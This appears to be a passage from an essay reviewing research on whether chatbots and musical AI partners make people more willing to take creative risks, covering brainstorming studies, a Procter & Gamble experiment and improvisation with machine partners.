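A person takes a creative risk when she shares an unfinished idea, departs from what the group has done before, or picks the bolder of two options. Researchers can observe all of these acts. For example, they could ask people to write down their ideas privately and count how many they share, or offer a team a choice between a safe design and a bold one.

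Originality scores are a less direct sign of creative risk-taking, because a chatbot can raise them without the person taking any risk. Suppose a designer thinks of eight ordinary ideas and two strange ones, and judges would give each ordinary idea 1 point for originality and each strange one 4. If she shares only the ordinary ideas, her average is 1. If she shares all ten, it is 1.6. If she shares only the ordinary ideas and a chatbot adds five worth 3 points each, the list's average is about 1.8.

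Flow scores, like those from the drummer experiment, are also only an indirect sign, because they measure absorption and not daring.

Creative risk also depends on who is watching. When a designer types a strange idea into a private chat, nobody else sees it fail, so she takes a creative risk only when she repeats it to her colleagues. A machine could make people much more adventurous in private without changing what they say in meetings.

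### Whether people fear a machine's judgement

People hold ideas back when they worry that others will think badly of them, which psychologists call *evaluation apprehension*. *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner* (Wieland, de Wit and de Rooij, 2022) cites research in which this worry especially discouraged people from sharing their most original ideas. People may take more creative risks with a machine if it doesn't judge them or talk about them to others.

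People expect less judgement from machines. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 199 American workers how capable humans and AI systems are of judging people negatively. On a scale from 1 to 7, humans averaged 6.20 and AI 3.76.

In one experiment, 600 people imagined arriving late for work and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. They then wrote about it to what they believed was either a coworker or an AI, and everyone heard the same recorded, comforting reply. Fear of the listener's judgement averaged 3.45 out of 5 with the coworker and 3.00 with the AI. In a second experiment with 1,099 people, fear of judgement was also lower with the AI than with a stranger on a support line, so the difference did not depend on knowing the listener.

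In a third experiment, which used real conversations, 448 people each described an unpleasant encounter they had had and received one reply, either from another person or from the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fear of being judged was again lower with the AI, at 1.39 compared with 1.74. But when Raveendhran and Foulk counted words for anger, sadness, anxiety and other negative emotions in what people had written, they found no significant difference. Word counts are a crude measure, though, and in a later experiment people who thought they were talking to an AI reported expressing negative emotions more freely.

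Gossip seems to be a smaller concern. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people sharing an emotional experience expect more confidentiality from an AI chatbot than from a human partner, but only by 0.17 standard deviations on average.

These experiments were about emotional support, and people may have different fears when they propose a product or a melody. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) comes closer to creative work. It reports that participants shared with an AI unpolished thoughts they would have hidden from directors or peers to protect their professional image, though the evidence is self-reported. The paper also warns that an actor may lose some motivation and energy when no director or audience is there to impress.

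### More ideas without less fear

Wieland and colleagues tested how fear affects brainstorming. They asked 120 Dutch speakers to spend ten minutes suggesting ways to deal with overpopulation, a topic they chose because some ideas might be taboo. Half of the participants thought they were chatting with a student assistant and the other half with a chatbot. Both groups were chatting with the same automated script, which sent 14 prepared ideas at set times. It also sent the message "What kind of ideas are those…" once, to remind people that their partner could judge them.

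People who believed they had a chatbot partner offered 12.9 ideas on average, compared with 8.7 for those who believed they had a human one. Their ideas also covered more themes, 29.8 compared with 22.2. But evaluation apprehension was almost the same, at 2.57 and 2.58 out of 5. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably no more than about a quarter of a point. Raveendhran and Foulk found drops of 0.35 to 0.45 on their own five-point scale, so the benefit they found for emotional support may not carry over to brainstorming.

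One statement in the questionnaire came close to measuring risk directly. It was about whether people had held back ideas so that their partner would not think them weird or crazy. Wieland and colleagues published only the combined score for all the statements, so their results can't show whether people held back fewer ideas with the chatbot.

*IdeaBot* (Hwang and Won, 2021) reports a similar pattern. In the first experiment, 63 online workers spent ten minutes thinking of ways to save water and energy with either a simple chatbot or a research assistant. Both partners drew on the same ten common suggestions. People who worked with the chatbot contributed more ideas and more original ones, although average originality across both groups was only 1.27 out of 3. In a second experiment, everyone chatted with the research assistant, but some believed it was a bot. Those who believed this also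 produced more ideas and more original ones, so the belief alone made a difference.

Hwang and Won suggested that people worry less about a bot's judgement. Yet participants in the first experiment were no less concerned about the chatbot's feedback than about the assistant's. They also found the chatbot more dominant and felt more pressure to contribute, perhaps because it kept asking whether they had other ideas. The extra ideas may therefore have come from pressure rather than a sense of safety. Manners could also explain them, since a person chatting with a student may pause to react to the student's suggestions but feel free to ignore a bot's and keep typing.

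Some people may still benefit from a partner they find less intimidating. In the first experiment, people who were very anxious about speaking in groups had more confidence in their creative ability after working with the chatbot than after working with the assistant. Such people might speak up more in their teams if they could try out their ideas on a machine first, but neither experiment observed participants in a later meeting.

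### Why a machine might make people play safe

An unpredictable partner can instead discourage risk-taking. In the earlier example of the bold move, a player who couldn't tell whether her partner would follow did best by always playing safe. A very fluent partner may also discourage it. If a chatbot offers a complete, well-written proposal in the first minute, a designer's own half-formed idea may look poor beside it, and she can avoid the embarrassment of defending her idea by adopting the chatbot's.

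Some people seem to be aware of this danger. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes groups that listed the possible benefits and harms of AI products. One member said nobody in the group had wanted to use the AI until they had come up with their own ideas. Another worried that without the AI, "maybe we would come with different ideas". The paper recommends using AI as a facilitator and a source of expertise, not as another participant with ideas.

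These comments show reluctance but do not measure any loss of boldness. The AI improved the quality of the groups' work for one of the two products assessed, and its suggestions were as creative as the human ones. *Designing AI for team ideation*, by Xiao, Chen and Liu, describes a 2017 experiment by Chan and colleagues that provides better evidence that timing matters. In that experiment, uninvited suggestions far removed from a person's own ideas could reduce creativity, especially while the person was already producing ideas fluently.

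A partner that does too much may also weaken people's belief in their own ability. *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Min Tang and colleagues with 202 university students in Germany. The students worked in pairs, alone with Google, or alone with ChatGPT under one of two sets of instructions. They had to find unusual uses for trousers and for a fork, imagine the consequences of a world without food, and solve a related problem.

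Human judges rated the ideas of students who worked in pairs as the most original on all three open-ended tasks, with the biggest advantage on the fork task. Students who used ChatGPT did no better than those who used Google, and the groups did not differ significantly on the problem-solving task. Only the pairs became more confident in their creativity. They saw their partner as an equal contributor, while students who used ChatGPT thought it had done most of the creative work.

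That loss of credit could discourage later risks, because someone who attributes a success to the machine has less reason to trust her own next strange idea. The experiment did not follow the students long enough to find out. It also measured the originality of their work, so it can't show whether the human pairs were bolder or had two people thinking instead of one.

An automated scoring system gave the opposite result from the judges, rating the ChatGPT-assisted ideas as more creative. The researchers attributed this to ChatGPT's longer answers. Its advantage disappeared when they controlled for length.

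### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on creative work with 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, the household goods company. The employees spent a day in 2024 working on real problems from their own parts of the business, knowing that managers would see the best proposals.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Each pair had one research and development specialist and one commercial specialist. Experts rated each proposal's quality without knowing which group it came from. The table shows differences from the average for people who worked alone without AI, measured in standard deviations.

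| | Quality | Length in words | Change in positive emotions | Change in negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 381 | 0 | 0 |
| Two people | +0.24 | 412 | +0.27 | −0.14 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 886 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 925 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

A person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The difference in quality between pairs with and without AI was not statistically significant. The proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, and the human judges may have given some credit for length.

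Among people who worked alone without AI, technical specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. A marketing employee who proposes a change to a product's chemistry takes a creative risk, because she departs from what colleagues expect of her and may look foolish to the chemists. The AI may have made people more willing to take this risk, or GPT-4 may have supplied the technical ideas itself. The researchers scored the finished proposals, which can't show whether an employee suggested a technical idea herself or accepted one from GPT-4.

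The emotional results can also be interpreted in more than one way. The study counted enthusiasm, energy and excitement as positive emotions, and anxiety, frustration and distress as negative ones. Less anxiety might make it easier to take a risk, but the researchers did not ask what people were anxious about. Participants had also signed up to learn about AI, so those who never got to use it during the task may have enjoyed the day less. Conversations with the chatbot were not confidential either, because the researchers recorded every prompt and reply.

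The task did involve one choice, because everyone wrote down five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea, as judged by the experts, about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. People with AI still ended up with better ideas, because their five were better to begin with. The gap between the best and worst ideas was about the same in every group, so the ideas had not become too similar to tell apart.

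People with AI may have missed the best idea for reasons other than caution, such as choosing the most polished idea or a strange one that the experts disliked. Dell'Acqua and colleagues could test for caution with their existing material by asking judges to rate how bold each of the five ideas is and checking whether people with AI tended to choose the tamer ones.

### Improving over several rounds

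People may not learn to create more boldly with an AI just by using it for longer than the one day the Procter & Gamble employees had. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) describes three experiments by Yingyue Luna Luan, Yeun Joon Kim and Jing Zhou that give reason to doubt it. In the first, 162 people suggested creative ways to do things such as save water or keep a park clean, either with or without an AI. The human-AI pairs did not become more creative over ten rounds.

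The second experiment, with 166 people, examined the conversations to find out why. Sometimes the person proposed an idea and the AI responded, and sometimes the person asked the AI for ideas. Neither approach made the pairs more creative over time. Developing an idea together, with the person and the AI criticising and refining it in turn, did help, but pairs did not do more of this as the rounds went on.

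In the third experiment, also with 166 people, the researchers told participants to concentrate on developing ideas together. According to the University of Cambridge, participants had to exchange feedback and refine existing ideas rather than keep generating new ones. This time creativity improved significantly from round to round.

Developing an idea with a machine exposes a person more than asking it for a list, because the person has to show it unfinished work and accept criticism. In a human team, this would take some psychological safety. The third experiment suggests that people were able to do this with an AI but mostly had not thought to, since a simple instruction was enough to get them to do it. This is encouraging for designers, because giving people an instruction is much easier than building their trust.

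However, the experiment measured the creativity of the joint result, so part of the improvement may have come from better contributions by the AI. Refining an idea can also make it safer. A musician who polishes an odd phrase with a machine may improve it or make it more ordinary.

### Waiting for a request or speaking up

How an AI joins in might affect how much people contribute. Xiao and colleagues tested this with 52 students, mostly of design, who worked in pairs on ways to improve shared bedrooms and a campus cafeteria. A hidden researcher operated the AI, using suggestions from ChatGPT. The AI offered ideas unprompted to some pairs and only on request to others. Each pair had one session in which the AI introduced new topics and another in which it elaborated on the pair's own ideas.

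Whether the AI spoke up or waited made little measurable difference. Pairs with the active AI felt slightly closer (5.42 out of 7, versus 5.10), but the difference was not significant. The AI's behavior also had no measurable effect on team climate, a questionnaire score that includes how safe people feel about participating. But if the pairs were split evenly, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.1 standard deviations, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

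The content of the suggestions mattered more. Pairs scored 17.4 for the flow of different ideas when the AI suggested new topics, compared with 11.3 when it elaborated on theirs. With new topics, their final designs were more practicable but less complete. They also took up far more of the AI's suggestions, so some of the extra variety came from the AI. Team climate was about the same in both sessions, and the students may well have been no bolder in the session that produced more ideas.

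### The case for surprise

Some artists object to making machine partners predictable. *Five Provocations for a More Creative TAS* (Benford, Hazzard and colleagues, 2023), a paper on trustworthy autonomous systems (TAS) by researchers who work with artists, argues that creative machines should leave room for failure, ambiguity, play and loss of control, and act as co-creators instead of tools. Craig Vear, one of these researchers and a designer of the robot arm in the *Jess+* study, wants a musical robot to "prioritise emergence, surprise, mischief, not expectation".

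Their main musical example is *Climb!*, a duet by the composer Maria Kallionpää for a pianist and a piano that can play itself. The piece takes different routes depending on whether the pianist plays certain difficult passages correctly. A perfectly reliable performance would have been dull. Pianists sometimes made mistakes on purpose to reach a different route, and at other times they had to improvise because the piano failed to play its part.

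A partner that never surprises anyone adds little to an improvisation. When a piano program plays an odd chord, a saxophonist may respond with something she would never have planned. The chord's ambiguity can also help, because she may hear an intention in it that the program never had and build a good phrase on that.

But the surprises in *Climb!* took place within rules the pianist knew. She knew which passages were tests and what would happen if she passed or failed, and the audience could follow her progress on an app. The whole system once broke down and the performer had to apologise for having no performance to give, which nobody describes as a creative opportunity. A band can rely on a drummer who is famous for unexpected fills. Similarly, Benford and colleagues say that musicians come to trust Vear's robots by repeatedly finding that they behave in character.

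A machine partner can therefore show how sure it is and still play something surprising. A saxophonist who sees that the partner's confidence is low still doesn't know which chord the piano will play next. Displaying the upcoming chords removes more of the surprise, and five of the six musicians who tried ReaLJam found the music more interesting when the program hid them. For an improviser who values surprise, showing only the partner's confidence may be a better compromise than showing its full plan.

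Even that signal could have a drawback. If a light marks the odd chord as a guess, the saxophonist may dismiss it, when she might otherwise have taken it for a bold choice and built on it. An experimenter could test this by giving musicians the same odd chords with and without the light and counting how often they build on them.

### Being able to stop or discard

The other safeguard in the artists' examples is control. In one, a mechanical rodeo bull bucks more as the rider breathes harder. Riders enjoy losing control of it, but they land on an inflatable cushion, and an operator watches and can stop the machine with a switch. Benford and colleagues call this approach "responsible irresponsibility".

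The earlier example of the bold move shows why an exit might encourage risk. A bold move gains 4 points if the partner follows and loses 6 if it doesn't, so the player should expect to gain only if the chance of success is above 60%. Suppose she can break off after a few notes, before the clash is obvious, and lose only 1 point. The chance then only has to be above 20%. If the partner follows half the time, she gains an average of 1.5 points per bold move, even though she knows no more about the partner than before.

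In Mayer and colleagues' terms, being able to delete a machine's output reduces the risk a person perceives but does not change how much they trust the machine. People who become more adventurous for this reason are therefore not necessarily showing trust in it. They may even be bolder because they do not need to trust it.

Research on creative systems suggests that user control is valuable, but it hasn't tested whether control affects risk-taking. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) covered 62 papers on artistic work with AI and found that systems with more user control gave people more satisfaction, more trust and a stronger sense that the work was theirs. For example, a drawing robot called Cobbie adds to a sketch only when the user hands it the pen, and only in the area the user selects. In another study, people disliked an improvising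 program that led for most of the interaction.

However, people sometimes want the machine to offer ideas without being asked. Singh and colleagues describe writers who welcomed unrequested suggestions when they thought of the program as someone proposing ideas, but found them distracting when they thought of it as taking dictation. In Hwang and Won's first experiment, people contributed more ideas with the chatbot partly because it seemed dominant. Being able to reject a suggestion may matter more than being the only one who can make suggestions.

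Being able to back out helps more in a studio than on stage. In a studio, a saxophonist can record ten takes with a piano program and keep one. If each take has a 10% chance of being brilliant, she has a 65% chance of getting at least one that is, though she still has to recognise it. On stage, she can abandon a phrase but can't take back the notes the audience has heard.

Being able to discard failed attempts in rehearsal could also help her on stage, because she can test moves she would otherwise avoid. If she tries the distant key twenty times, she learns how often the program follows her there. A human pianist who is adventurous in rehearsal may turn cautious in front of television cameras. An audience doesn't affect the program, so it should follow her about as often at the concert if its developer hasn't changed it and the music is similar.
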